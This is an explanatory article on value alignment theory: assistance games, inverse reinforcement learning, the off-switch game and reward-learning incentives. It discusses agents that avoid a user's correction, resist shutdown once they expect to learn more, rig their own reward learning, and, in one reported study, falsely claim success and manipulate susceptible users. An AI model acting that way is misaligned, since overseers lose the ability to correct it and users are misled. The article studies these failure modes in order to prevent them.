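# Active learning and active teaching in value alignment: when an agent should ask about preferences and when a person should teach them

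## Serving a person whose preferences are unknown

An AI agent that works for a person usually starts out knowing only part of what that person wants. It can learn more through active learning, in which the agent chooses what to ask or observe, or through active teaching, in which the person chooses what to show or say with the agent's understanding in mind. Both are studied as part of value alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people want, and much of their theory came from work on robots in small simulated worlds.

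*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses the example of a person teaching a robot to make coffee. If she silently and efficiently makes a cup while the robot watches, she teaches it poorly, because it sees only one run in which nothing goes wrong. Explanations and questions would make the coffee take longer, but the robot would learn more. She could explain the steps, show the robot where the backup supplies are, and tell it what to do about a pot that has sat too long on the heating plate. The robot could ask what the button with the steam symbol does and try making coffee under her guidance, even if the first cups are undrinkable.

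A *state* describes the world at one moment, for example that the pot is empty and the plate is hot. An *action* is something the person or agent can do in that state, and a *policy* is a rule for picking actions, sometimes at random with set probabilities. The *reward function* scores outcomes by how much the person values them. The agent may know some of it in advance, such as that a flooded kitchen is bad. θ (theta) stands for the part it does not know, such as whether the person prefers coffee or tea, how strong she likes it, and how much an interruption before eight o'clock annoys her. The agent's *belief* is its probability distribution over the possible values of θ.

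A robot should learn a person's preferences, θ, without adopting them as its own. If it sees someone reach for coffee every morning, it should not come to want coffee itself. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues avoid this by giving the robot one fixed aim, to maximise the person's reward. Learning then changes only the robot's belief about what that aim requires.

### From behaviour to belief

Behaviour is evidence about θ only if the agent has some account of how preferences lead to behaviour. The usual account is the Boltzmann model, also called noisy rationality: the person picks better options more often, but not always. In state s, the probability that she takes action a is

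P(a | s, θ) = exp(β · Q(s, a; θ)) / Σ exp(β · Q(s, a′; θ)),

where the sum runs over all the actions a′ open to her. Q(s, a; θ) is the total reward she can expect from taking a and carrying on from there, and β measures how reliably she chooses well. At β = 0 she chooses at random. As β grows she comes closer to always taking the best option.

Suppose a robot thinks it 30% likely that she wants coffee and 70% likely that she wants tea. The drink she wants is worth 1 to her and the other is worth 0, and she can either press the button on the coffee machine or fill the kettle. With β = 2, a coffee drinker presses the button with probability e²/(e² + 1), about 0.88, and a tea drinker does so with probability 0.12. She presses it. Bayes' rule multiplies each prior probability by the probability of what the robot saw, then rescales:

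P(coffee | button) = (0.30 × 0.88) / (0.30 × 0.88 + 0.70 × 0.12) ≈ 0.76.

A second press the next morning raises the figure to 0.96. How far a single observation moves the belief depends heavily on β:

| β the robot assumes | Belief in coffee after she presses the button | Belief in coffee after she fills the kettle |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 30% |
| 0.5 | 41% | 21% |
| 2 | 76% | 5% |
| 5 | 98% | 0.3% |

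*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) derives this formula by assuming the robot knows only that the person's choices fall short of the best one, on average, by no more than some margin. Of all the probability distributions that fit this assumption, the Boltzmann distribution has the maximum entropy, meaning that it adds no further assumption about how she chooses. A wider margin corresponds to a lower β. The model is still the default in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which tunes language models on people's comparisons between outputs. According to *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026), the standard approach in RLHF treats β as one fixed number for the overall noisiness of the feedback.

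The bottom row of the table shows the danger in that. A robot that assumes β = 5 and sees a sleepy coffee drinker fill the kettle by mistake will almost rule out coffee. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) reports, from both experiments and theory, that overestimating β is particularly harmful to reward inference, and that estimating β from the person's behaviour helps. It also helped with several systematic biases, which a Boltzmann model with a fitted β can often approximate.

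*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) tested how well the Boltzmann model predicts real people in the building game Minecraft, where people constructed houses from a blueprint. One of the simulated builders approximated the Boltzmann model by training on reward alone. It scored about 12 on cross entropy, a measure of prediction error where lower is better, while models trained to imitate recorded players scored about 2. It also built much faster than people did, finishing 79% of a house in three minutes when human subjects had finished 25%. The test covers only one game and one way of fitting the model, and the builder's speed suggests that β was set too high, so the result is stronger evidence against near-perfect rationality than against the Boltzmann formula itself.

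*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) points to random-utility models, common in marketing research, as an alternative. These models assume that a person always takes the option that seems best to her, but that her sense of each option's worth varies. A person may also still be finding out what she likes. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) notes that the Boltzmann model does not itself describe learning. To cover someone trying her first espresso, the model needs an extra assumption, such as that her estimates of reward approach the truth over time.

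### Inverse reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning uses a reward function to find good behaviour, whereas inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from behaviour. It assumes that the behaviour is good, or nearly so, by that reward function. The coffee calculation was a very small example. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) noted a basic difficulty, which is that many reward functions fit the same behaviour. A function that scores every outcome as zero, for example, fits any behaviour. Their heuristic was to prefer reward functions under which the observed policy most clearly outperforms the alternatives. Bayesian versions start instead from a prior belief over reward functions.

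Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, also spelled out two implicit assumptions of the method: the robot only watches, and the person acts as an expert in isolation, ignoring the robot's need to learn. These assumptions would suit a robot watching through a hidden camera much better than one standing in the kitchen with the person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that expert behaviour of this kind is in general not the best way to teach.

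The assumption can also cap what the robot is able to learn, however competent the person is. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, give an example with building blocks. A person and a robot have stacked two blocks, and the person has one of two shapes in mind. For shape A the only good next move is to put a block at the side. For shape B a block at the side and a block on top are equally good. The person wants A and puts her block at the side. A robot that takes her for a flawless builder working alone reasons that an A-builder makes this move with probability 1 and a B-builder with probability ½. If its prior belief in A was b, its new belief is

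b / (b + ½(1 − b)) = 2b / (1 + b).

If the robot starts at b = 0.30, its belief in A rises only to 0.46, so it still thinks B is more likely and builds B. A higher β cannot help, since the calculation already assumes that she chooses perfectly. Placing her block on top would not help either, because only someone building B would do that. Whenever the robot starts with less than one-third belief in A, no move by the person can stop it from completing the wrong shape.

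### The assistance game

An assistance game drops both assumptions. It is a game in which a person and an agent share the person's reward function but only the person knows it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced it under the name cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, or CIRL. Some earlier models had already given a robot a hidden goal to help with, but they treated the person as part of the environment, like the weather. Here she is a player who can plan around what the robot believes. A game consists of the following elements, with H for the human and R for the robot:

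| Element | Meaning | In the kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| S | the possible states of the world, visible to both players | what is in the pot, whether the plate is hot |
| A^H, A^R | the actions open to the person and to the robot | press, pour, point, wait |
| T | the probability of each next state, given the present state and both actions | pressing the button usually fills the pot |
| Θ | the possible values of θ; only the person sees the true one | coffee or tea |
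| R(s, a^H, a^R; θ) | the shared reward function | 1 if she gets the drink she wants |
| P₀ | the starting probabilities of states and of θ, known to both players | 30% coffee, 70% tea |
| γ | a discount factor between 0 and 1 that gives later rewards less weight | tomorrow's cup counts slightly less |

Play begins when chance draws a starting state and a θ from P₀. In each round both players see the current state and choose their actions, each then sees what the other did, the shared reward accrues and the world moves on. The robot's policy can draw only on past states and actions, so it earns reward without getting to read the score. (Otherwise it could often work θ out from the numbers.) Both players want to maximise the same quantity:

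J = E[ Σ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ^H, aₜ^R; θ) ],

the expected discounted sum of reward over all rounds t. No term in this sum pays for teaching or learning. They are worth doing only because a robot with a better belief earns more reward later, which also means that the best play may involve very little of either.

Games in which several players each hold private information are normally very hard to solve, since each player must keep track of what the others believe, including what they believe about each other. The assistance game is easier because the only private information is θ, the person's preferences, which never change. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used this to turn the game into a planning problem for a single decision-maker, an imaginary coordinator who sees everything that both players see, but not θ. Each round, the coordinator gives the robot an action and gives the person a rule, such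 as "if you want coffee, press the button; if you want tea, fill the kettle". The person applies the rule to her own θ. The coordinator's problem is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which the decision-maker cannot see the full state and has to act on a belief about it. Each hidden state pairs a world state with a value of θ, so there are |S|·|Θ| of them, the number of world states times the number of possible preferences.

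In the cooking game of Malik and colleagues, a person wants either a sandwich or tomato soup, and the robot does not know which. If the kitchen can hold zero, one or two portions each of bread, meat and tomato, there are 27 world states. Pairing each with one of the two recipes gives 54 hidden states.

A second result is that some optimal pair of policies uses only the current state and the robot's belief about θ, plus θ itself in the person's policy. This follows because the best next action in any POMDP depends on the past only through the current belief, and both players of an assistance game can see the world state. The robot therefore doesn't need a record of past actions, such as which mornings she pressed the button.

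### Coordination and computation

The reduction gives the best result the pair could achieve by agreeing on a joint plan before the person learned her own θ. Real people don't make such agreements, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call programming both players "clearly infeasible in reality".

A game can have several optimal plans that contradict each other. *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes a robot that trains with a person in a place where lava makes no difference, then works alone in a place where it does. During training, the person can choose between two equally good routes. The pair could use the first route to mean "lava is fine" and the second to mean "avoid lava", or the reverse, and both conventions are optimal. If the person follows one convention and the robot follows the other, the robot gets her preference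 about lava wrong every time. The pair can also get stuck without a convention if she picks routes at random and the robot infers nothing from them, because neither can improve the outcome by changing alone.

Computation is the other obstacle. Solving POMDPs is PSPACE-complete, so in practice only small problems can be solved exactly. The coordinator's version is harder still, because every possible rule for the person counts as a separate action. With four actions for each player and two recipes, there are 4² × 4 = 64 combinations at each step, and with ten recipes there are more than four million. Malik and colleagues removed the factor due to the person's rules. Because the person knows θ, the planner can directly compute her best reply to any robot plan and discard all her other rules. In a game with two ingredients and three recipes, this cut solving time from 395 seconds to about a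 tenth of a second. With four recipes, the older method ran out of memory.

Exact methods still handle only toy problems, and recent progress has come from giving up either exactness or generality. Laidlaw and colleagues used approximate planning for a Minecraft assistant that faces more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goal houses. It searches ahead with a neural network that predicts the goal and the person's next moves. With a simulated builder, it cut the builder's place-and-break actions from 200 to 158 and built 27% of the house itself. Human players rated its helpfulness 3.1 out of 5, against 4.0 for an expert human assistant and 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate one. But the assistant learned the best response to a fixed model of how people build. This replaces the coordination problem with a prediction problem, so the assistant's performance depends on how accurately that model predicts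 people. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac instead solve exactly a restricted class of games, in which the person and the robot can each work out independently which action goes with which goal, so a single move identifies the goal.

*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) separates the difficulty of computation from the difficulty of coordination. The game repeats many times, the person's preference may differ from round to round, and the assistant sees her action and, afterwards, the reward. The paper gives efficient learning rules for both players whose average reward approaches at least 1 − 1/e, about 63%, of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned. No efficient method can guarantee a larger fraction unless RP and NP, two complexity classes that most theorists think are distinct, are the same. This limit holds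 even when one planner controls both players, so poor coordination does not cause it. Coordination affects how quickly the players approach the 63% mark. If they start with a shared code that links sequences of her actions to policies for the assistant, their total shortfall from that mark grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds T. Without the code, the paper's bound on the shortfall grows as T^(3/4).

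### Four sources of evidence

An agent can learn about θ by watching the person, asking them, acting to gain information, or being taught. These methods differ in who decides what the agent sees and in what the person is trying to do while the agent learns.

Watching a person go about her own business takes no extra effort from her, but she may never happen to do the thing that would settle the agent's question. Asking lets the agent target exactly what it does not know. Because questions take her time and attention, whether to ask depends on how much the answer would improve later decisions, which is called the value of information. The agent can also try something and see how she reacts, for example by making a weak coffee or starting on a wall. The Minecraft assistant learned this way. When it built walls too high, a player broke one block, and the assistant removed the rest of the extra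 height. Such trials can be quick and informative, but in a real kitchen some mistakes cannot be undone. In teaching, the person chooses the evidence because she expects the agent to learn from it. She knows the answer, which helps, but she may misjudge what the agent has already understood.

Other classifications group feedback differently. Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, surveyed 141 papers and sorted feedback along nine dimensions. They also describe an older distinction between explicit feedback, which a person gives consciously, and implicit feedback, such as a facial expression. The wince at the weak coffee is implicit and the broken block is explicit, but both are responses to something the agent did. All four sources can also share the same mathematics, since Jeon, Milli and Dragan showed how to treat demonstrations,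 corrections and comparisons as noisy choices from a set of options.

The agent has to correctly identify the person's options and her purpose. Suppose she opens a cupboard while the coffee jar on the counter is still full. If she is only making coffee, opening it is a mistake or a sign that she wants something else from the cupboard. If she is teaching, she is showing the agent where the backup supplies are.

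## Why an agent would seek an answer, avoid it or steer it

An agent that learns from a person can also influence what it learns. It can ask her a question, avoid her, or act so that she gives one answer rather than another. Which of these scores highest depends on how its designers define the quantity it maximises.

The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano illustrated this with a delivery robot in an article on Arbital, a website about mathematics and AI alignment. The robot has to bring the user an item from a shop. From what it has seen so far, it estimates a 60% chance that she wants the item at her home and a 40% chance that she wants it at her office. Delivering to the right address is worth 1 and delivering to the wrong one is worth 0. The robot finds the reward function that best explains the user's behaviour so far and maximises it, so it heads for her home.

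One route passes the restaurant where she is having lunch. If she sees the robot going the wrong way, she can tell it, and it will understand. Ideally the robot would go and find her, but under this rule it will take a longer route to keep out of her sight.

### Why the robot takes the detour

The argument rests on four premises:

1. The robot scores every plan by its current best guess, which gives 1 to a delivery at her home and 0 to a delivery at her office.
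2. It can predict its own behaviour, so it expects to go to the office if she corrects it.
3. It puts the chance of a correction at 40% if it passes the restaurant, because that is how likely it thinks she is to want the office.
4. A detour costs less than 0.4.

Passing the restaurant then scores 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6, while a detour with a penalty of 0.1 scores 0.9. The order is reversed under the user's own preferences, because passing the restaurant gets the item to the right place for certain and is worth 1, while the detour is worth 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5. The robot has all its facts right. The error comes from the rule, which uses a guess made when the robot knew less to score a future in which it knows more.

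Scoring plans by a weighted average of the two reward functions reduces the fault but does not remove it. Home then scores 0.6 and the office 0.4. If the robot passes the restaurant, it ends up at home with probability 0.6 and at the office with probability 0.4, for an average score of 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52. Going home unseen scores 0.6, so the robot will still accept a penalty of up to 0.08 to avoid her.

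Making the robot less perceptive does not help either. If it ignores what she tells it, it will deliver to her home even when she objects, and it will still take the detour if she might switch it off. Christiano notes that if it listens but fails to foresee that its reward function may change, it can go in circles and achieve nothing.

### Two remedies

Christiano offers two solutions and thinks any workable design needs at least one of them. The first is to let the robot learn preferences about process as well as outcomes. The user would say no if asked whether the robot should dodge her so that she cannot correct it, and the robot can learn this just as it learns where she wants her parcels. Agents that do whatever their user would approve of work this way, as do agents that imitate her. Such an agent will still ask useful questions, provided she thinks it should.

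The drawback is that the robot no longer learns only what she values. She has no basic interest in how a robot makes decisions, so these preferences work more like standing instructions. Christiano considers the approach more ad hoc and less principled than the alternative, although it suits agents with limited memory that can only approximate. It also relies on the robot correctly predicting her objections, including those to tricks she has never thought of.

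The other remedy is to give the robot the fixed objective of maximising the reward function that all the evidence would support, including evidence it has not yet seen. What the user values then becomes a question of fact, like the location of the restaurant. Passing her table now scores 1 and the detour scores 0.6 minus the penalty for taking it, so the robot goes past the restaurant. The definition has to include future evidence, because if it covers only past observations, the robot takes the detour again.

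The assistance game uses this second remedy. Christiano finds it more intuitively attractive and fairly easy to build in simple domains. In general, though, it needs a probability distribution that links every possible sequence of observations to what the user wants, and a real robot cannot compute the resulting beliefs exactly. Designers must also decide how to weigh conflicting reward functions when the evidence never settles which is right.

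### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines whether an agent with such an objective would let a person switch it off. A robot is considering an action worth u to the person, but it does not know u. It can act at once, disabling its off switch if necessary. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can defer by announcing the action and waiting for the person to let it go ahead or switch it off.

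Suppose she allows the action exactly when u is at least 0. Deferring is then worth E[max(u, 0)], because she picks the better option for whatever value u really has. A robot that decides alone has to pick one option for all values of u, and gets max(E[u], 0). The central result is that

E[max(u, 0)] ≥ max(E[u], 0).

This holds because max(u, 0) is never less than u or 0, so its average cannot be less than 0 or the average of u. Deferring is strictly better whenever the robot thinks u might be positive and might be negative.

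*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) works through an example from Stuart Russell, one of the game's inventors. Alice's AI assistant, Rob, is considering an expensive hotel for her. Rob thinks the booking could be worth anything from −40 to 60 to her, with every value equally likely, so booking without asking is worth 10 on average. If Rob asks, Alice says yes with probability 60%, and the bookings she accepts are worth 30 on average. She says no with probability 40%, which is worth 0. Asking is therefore worth 0.6 × 30 = 18. The extra 8 comes from her veto, which prevents a 40% chance of a booking worth −20 to her on average.

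The result depends on her decision being linked to u. If lightning were equally likely to hit the switch whatever the hotel was worth, Rob would gain nothing by waiting and might lose a booking worth 10. An agent that treats the person as a random part of its surroundings has the same reason to disable its switch.

### When uncertainty runs out

The gain from deferring shrinks as the agent becomes more certain. It also shrinks if Alice sometimes gives the wrong answer. Write P for E[max(u, 0)], the expected benefit from good bookings, and N for E[max(−u, 0)], the expected harm from bad ones. When booking looks good on average, and Alice errs at the same rate whatever the stakes, asking and obeying beats booking outright only if that rate is below N / (P + N). Neth discusses the first and last of these beliefs, and the others follow from the same arithmetic:

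| Rob's belief about u (all values equally likely) | Book without asking | Ask and obey, if Alice never errs | Gain | Error rate at which the gain is gone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −40 to 60 | 10 | 18 | 8 | 31% |
| −10 to 30 | 10 | 11.25 | 1.25 | 10% |
| −1 to 21 | 10 | 10.02 | 0.02 | 0.2% |
| −10 to 90 | 40 | 40.5 | 0.5 | 1.2% |

Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* uses this shrinkage to make the best-known objection to assistance games. In its example, an AI gives equal probability to three possible reward functions and starts acting on the first. When its programmers move towards the shutdown button, the AI infers that the first function is wrong and gives the other two equal probability. If a compromise between those two would score 40 by either one, and people left to themselves would score 60 by the right one, the AI would accept shutdown. But if it could dodge the button,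 study the programmers until it knew which function was right, and then score 100 by that function, it would resist shutdown because it expects to learn more.

Making the AI believe that it could never learn which function is right by watching people would remove its reason to defer, because it would also learn nothing from their move towards the button. The off-switch game avoids the problem only because the person's decision is the robot's sole source of information about u. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged that a robot with other sources might disable its switch, learn what it needs, and then decide whether to act.

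Defenders of assistance games reply that an AI which has correctly learned what people want, and serves it better than they could, is right to carry on. The Arbital article agrees, and adds that if designers could write a prior that reliably led to people's real values, they could simply tell the AI to learn and improve itself. But it objects that nobody knows how to write such a prior, and that people want an off switch precisely because the prior might be wrong.

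Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) gives a comic version, in which an AI tries to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. The AI may be quite unsure of the colour and eager to learn it, but if its prior covers only paperclip colours, no answer will make it stop producing paperclips. So the dispute is largely about the prior. The reply succeeds if the prior gives some weight to what people really want and the agent reasons well from that prior, and uncertainty alone guarantees neither condition.

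### When the person or the agent is mistaken

Neth's main objection is that the signal can be wrong, since Rob might mishear Alice or she might be deceiving herself. In the bottom row of the table, Rob is 90% sure that Alice will like the hotel, and booking without asking becomes the better choice once the error rate exceeds about 1.2%. At an error rate of 2%, booking still has an expected value of about +2.8 even after a clear "no", because Rob thinks the refusal is fairly likely to be a mistake.

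Rob loses nothing by learning Alice's answer if Rob can still ignore it. Deferring to her means doing what she says, so Rob can no longer book after a "no". Good's theorem, a classic result on the value of free information, therefore supports listening to Alice more directly than it supports obeying her. Neth adds that the theorem may not even support listening if an agent gives extra weight to the worst case or is not certain to update its beliefs correctly.

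Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had already allowed for human error. They assumed a noisily rational person, as in the Boltzmann model, and a robot whose belief about u is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². The gain from deferring is then

Δ = σ² · E[π′(u)] − |μ| · Pr(C).

Here π(u) is the probability that she lets the action go ahead, and π′(u) is how steeply this probability rises as the action gets better for her. C is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is the benefit of deferring to someone whose decisions follow her interests, and the second is the value that would be lost if her interventions were random. Their example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. The car should not offer the child an off switch, because it has little doubt about what it should do and the toddler's decisions give it little information about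 how to drive.

Many people would accept that conclusion and say that an agent ought not to obey a mistaken person. Neth replies that this sounds sensible only if the agent's prior is sensible. The off-switch game was attractive because designers would not have to specify the right reward function. Once answers can mislead, designers have to specify the right prior, which is presumably just as hard. *The Veto Variable* (2026) summarises a similar objection from Ryan Carey, that an agent with a wrong prior about a person's rationality or values can resist correction inside the framework meant to prevent this. The paper also describes a mechanism from Christiano, in which training rewards deference directly and penalises attempts to avoid shutdown. Like his first remedy, this does not rely on the agent staying uncertain.

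*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that a robot dealing with an imperfectly rational person will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain. But in calculations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched what the evidence justified. Extra uncertainty made it defer more and achieve less, and the loss was steeper when it had more actions to choose from.

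Deference can fail even when nobody makes a mistake. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, gave the person and the AI different information. She wants to delete some files and knows which version of the operating system she has. The AI knows whether the deletion code suits the old version or the new one. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0:

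| | Code for the old version | Code for the new version |
|---|---|---|
| She has the old version | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| She has the new version | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always defers, her best policy is to refuse on the old version and accept on the new one, which earns (−1 + 5)/4 = 1 on average. The pair does better if the AI runs old-version code without asking and defers only on new-version code, which earns (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 1.75. Full communication would solve the problem, because if either player can pass on everything they have observed, the other can make the whole decision. Partial fixes can backfire, since in some of these games the AI defers less when the person knows more. The AI in the example bypasses her in her own interest, but she would have trouble telling it apart from one that does so for worse reasons.

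### Choosing which answer to hear

In all these games u is already settled, and the agent can only find it out or fail to. A learning agent may also be able to decide what it will find. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, studied agents that learn a reward function and maximise it at the same time. They describe a learning process by the probabilities it gives to each reward function R after any complete history h of actions and observations, and they define three properties:

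- A process is *uninfluenceable* if the reward function depends only on facts about the environment, which the agent's actions cannot alter. All that the agent learns is which environment μ it is in, so P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) · P(μ | h), where the sum runs over the possible environments.
- A process is *unriggable* if the agent's policy makes no difference to the reward function it can expect to end up with, averaged over everything that might happen.
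- A process is *riggable* if the policy does make a difference to that average.

Their running example is a child who asks one parent for career advice and takes the answer as final. A child who ends up with the banker's reward function can earn 10, and one who ends up with the doctor's can earn only 1. The same rule for learning from a parent can have any of the three properties, depending on what the child believes beforehand:

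| The child's prior | Chance of "banker" from the mother | Chance of "banker" from the father | The learning process |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, and both careers are equally likely | 50% | 50% | uninfluenceable |
| All four pairs of answers are equally likely | 50% | 50% | unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say banker and the father doctor | 100% | 0% | riggable |

In the first row there is a fact to discover, and either parent will reveal it. In the last row the child learns nothing, and its choice of parent decides the career. The child will ask the mother even if doing so costs 1 point whichever career is right, because 10 − 1 = 9 is more than the 1 point available after asking the father. Yet asking her is worse than asking the father by both reward functions. Armstrong and colleagues call this sacrificing reward with certainty. They prove that an agent with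 an unriggable process never does it, and that any riggable process will produce it under some relabelling of the reward functions.

In the middle row, the choice of parent does not change the odds, so the child cannot push the average towards banking. But suppose that the mother would say banker and the father would say doctor, and that either answer would be final. If the process only uncovered facts, there would be one correct career, and both parents would have to name it. Their answers differ, so the choice of parent does influence the result.

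In one chess example, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black, and the agent is rewarded if its own side wins. Before the toss, the agent can swap the reward functions, so that it is rewarded if the other side wins. The chance of being rewarded for a white victory is one half either way, so the process is unriggable. The agent will still make the swap, because losing a chess game on purpose is much easier than winning one.

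Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, and Armstrong and colleagues prove a partial converse. For any unriggable process, there is an uninfluenceable one, possibly over a larger set of environments, that predicts the same observations and gives the same expected reward function after every history. The two processes therefore lead to the same optimal behaviour, so the theorem offers no protection against the chess player's trick. The matching uninfluenceable process may also involve strange reward functions. In one such process for the middle row, banking is worth 3/2 and medicine −1/2 in the world where both parents say banker.

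Their remedy is counterfactual, meaning it refers to what would have happened otherwise. An agent told to maximise whatever reward function an envelope contains in an hour can write that function itself. If its instructions instead refer to what the envelope would have contained had nobody switched the agent on, it gains nothing by forging a note. More generally, designers choose a default policy and define the correct reward function as the one the agent would have learned by following that policy. This makes any learning process uninfluenceable.

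Armstrong and colleagues tested the idea in a small grid with money on one side of the starting square and a stethoscope on the other. Each step carried a penalty of 0.1. The default policy was to walk straight to the mother, so her answer counted as correct.

| Prior | What the standard agent did | Its score by its own reckoning | Its true score | Score of the counterfactual agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
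| Mother says banker, father says doctor | asked the mother, then took the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both say doctor | took the money without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four pairs equally likely | asked the father, who was nearer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| The parents agree | asked the father | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first case, the standard agent asked a pointless question, since it already knew the mother's answer. In the second, like the delivery robot, it avoided a question whose answer would have lowered its score. The counterfactual agent did neither, but only because the designers had decided in advance that the mother was the authority. The designers must also define "asking" and "parent" precisely enough for a machine. Armstrong and colleagues warn that a learning process which people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, so it is hard to make the process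 unriggable and still let people correct the agent as they go.

### Agents that change what people want

The assistance game avoids rigging by assuming that θ never changes. Real preferences do change, and an assistant can help change them. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Bob, whose AI system can expose him to conspiracy theories. He would hate the first exposure, which scores −100, but it would turn him into a conspiracy theorist who scores each further exposure at +100. A system that maximizes the sum of his rewards, each scored by his preferences at the time, will convert him whenever it expects more than two rounds.

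Scoring everything by Bob's initial preferences removes the incentive to convert him. Armstrong and colleagues call such an objective uninfluenceable. But if Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system arrives, it will keep showing him conspiracy theories forever. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Their other example is a therapy chatbot that learns a client's preferences while he endorses unhealthy ways of thinking, and keeps encouraging that thinking when he might have begun to question it. They compared eight objectives and found that each either encourages influence that people may not want or is so cautious that the best policy is often to do nothing.

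The theory of learning in assistance games has a corresponding gap. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues give guarantees that hold only if a person's whole sequence of preferences is fixed before the first round. They also prove that learning to assist optimally faces fundamental limits when preferences can respond to earlier events.

Experiments with language models suggest that training can produce such influence without anyone intending it. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, repeatedly trained a small model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. The model learned to claim success or talk the user out of the trip when its booking tool failed. It also learned to leave out the drawbacks when users were considering something harmful, because simulated users who went ahead rated it better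 afterwards. Even when only 2% of users were open to manipulation, it learned to pick them out and behaved properly with everyone else. Filtering the training data with another model helped in some settings but led to subtler manipulation in others. The users were simulated and some of the incentives were artificial, so the results don't show how often deployed assistants manipulate people.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined a preference model, the kind developers use to score responses in training. The model was the size of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and had been trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. It sometimes gave higher scores to responses that could weaken a user's judgement than to better alternatives. For example, a response might make a value judgement for the user instead of helping her reach one. The model may have favoured such responses because people like them in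 the short term. The tendency was weaker than raw user feedback would suggest.

Evidence from real people shows that conversation with an AI can change the preferences the AI might be trying to learn. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), researchers instructed a chatbot to make harsh moral judgements more lenient and lenient ones stricter. The chatbot moved the judgements of 53 participants in the intended direction, and the researchers followed up 47 of them later. The sample was small and young, and the influence was deliberate.

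Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, found that talking to an AI shifted people's preferences even though nobody had told the AI to shift them. Participants said whether they would rather share an emotional experience with a person or an AI, and were then randomly assigned to one or the other. Five minutes with the AI made people more willing to choose it in future, including those who had wanted a person. In a 28-day study with OpenAI, 981 participants talked to an AI daily. Their preferences moved towards AI and away from people, but only when the conversations turned personal. If the AI asked these participants at the end of the study whom they would rather confide in, their answers would be sincere, but its own conversations with them would have helped shape those answers.

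Some attempts to influence people target how they express their preferences rather than the preferences themselves. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) tested whether training could get people to compare outcomes in the way a learning algorithm assumes they do. The researchers first taught every participant the same reward function, so the training targeted how people used it to answer. Outside an experiment, no one knows the true θ, so it is harder to tell whether a change in someone's answers comes from a change in what they want or in how they express it.

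*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes limits on influence instead of a ban. The system would still try to improve a person's well-being, but only through policies that her *meta-preferences* allow. Her meta-preferences limit how far the system may shift her preferences or beliefs, and determine whether it may set her short-term wants against her longer-term values or shape what she comes to care about. This resembles Christiano's first remedy, since the person's views about the process restrict how the system may pursue the outcome. It also has the same weakness, because a system that learns the limits from a person whose preferences it can shift may be able to shift the limits too.

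## When a question is worth its cost

A question takes up a person's time, and her answer may not change what the agent does. To decide whether to ask, the agent has to compare the best it can do now with the best it could expect to do after hearing her answer.

Christiano's delivery robot assigns a 60% probability to the user wanting her delivery at home and 40% to her wanting it at her office. A correct delivery is still worth 1, but suppose the robot now has the fixed aim of serving her, and so has no reason to keep out of her sight. If it acts at once, it goes to her home, with an expected value of 0.6. If it asks first and she always answers correctly, the expected value is 1 before counting the interruption. Her answer therefore adds 0.4, and the robot should ask if the interruption takes away less than that.

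In general, for an answer y and a choice of action a, the value of information is

VOI = E_y[ max_a E(R(a, θ) | y) ] − max_a E(R(a, θ)).

In the first term, the agent can pick a different action for each possible answer, while in the second it must pick one action for all of them. Raiffa and Schlaifer (1961) worked out this calculation in detail in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory*. They define the value of each possible answer as how much better the new best action is than the old one, given that answer. In the delivery case, "home" is worth 0 because the robot was going there anyway. "Office" is worth 1, and the robot hears it 40% of the time.

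They also show that an agent should never spend more on information than the loss it expects from acting immediately. The robot should therefore spend at most 0.4 on all its questions combined. This cap falls as the robot becomes more confident. If the robot assigns probability p to "home", a perfect answer is worth 1 − max(p, 1 − p), so when a question costs 0.1, the robot should ask only if p is between 10% and 90%.

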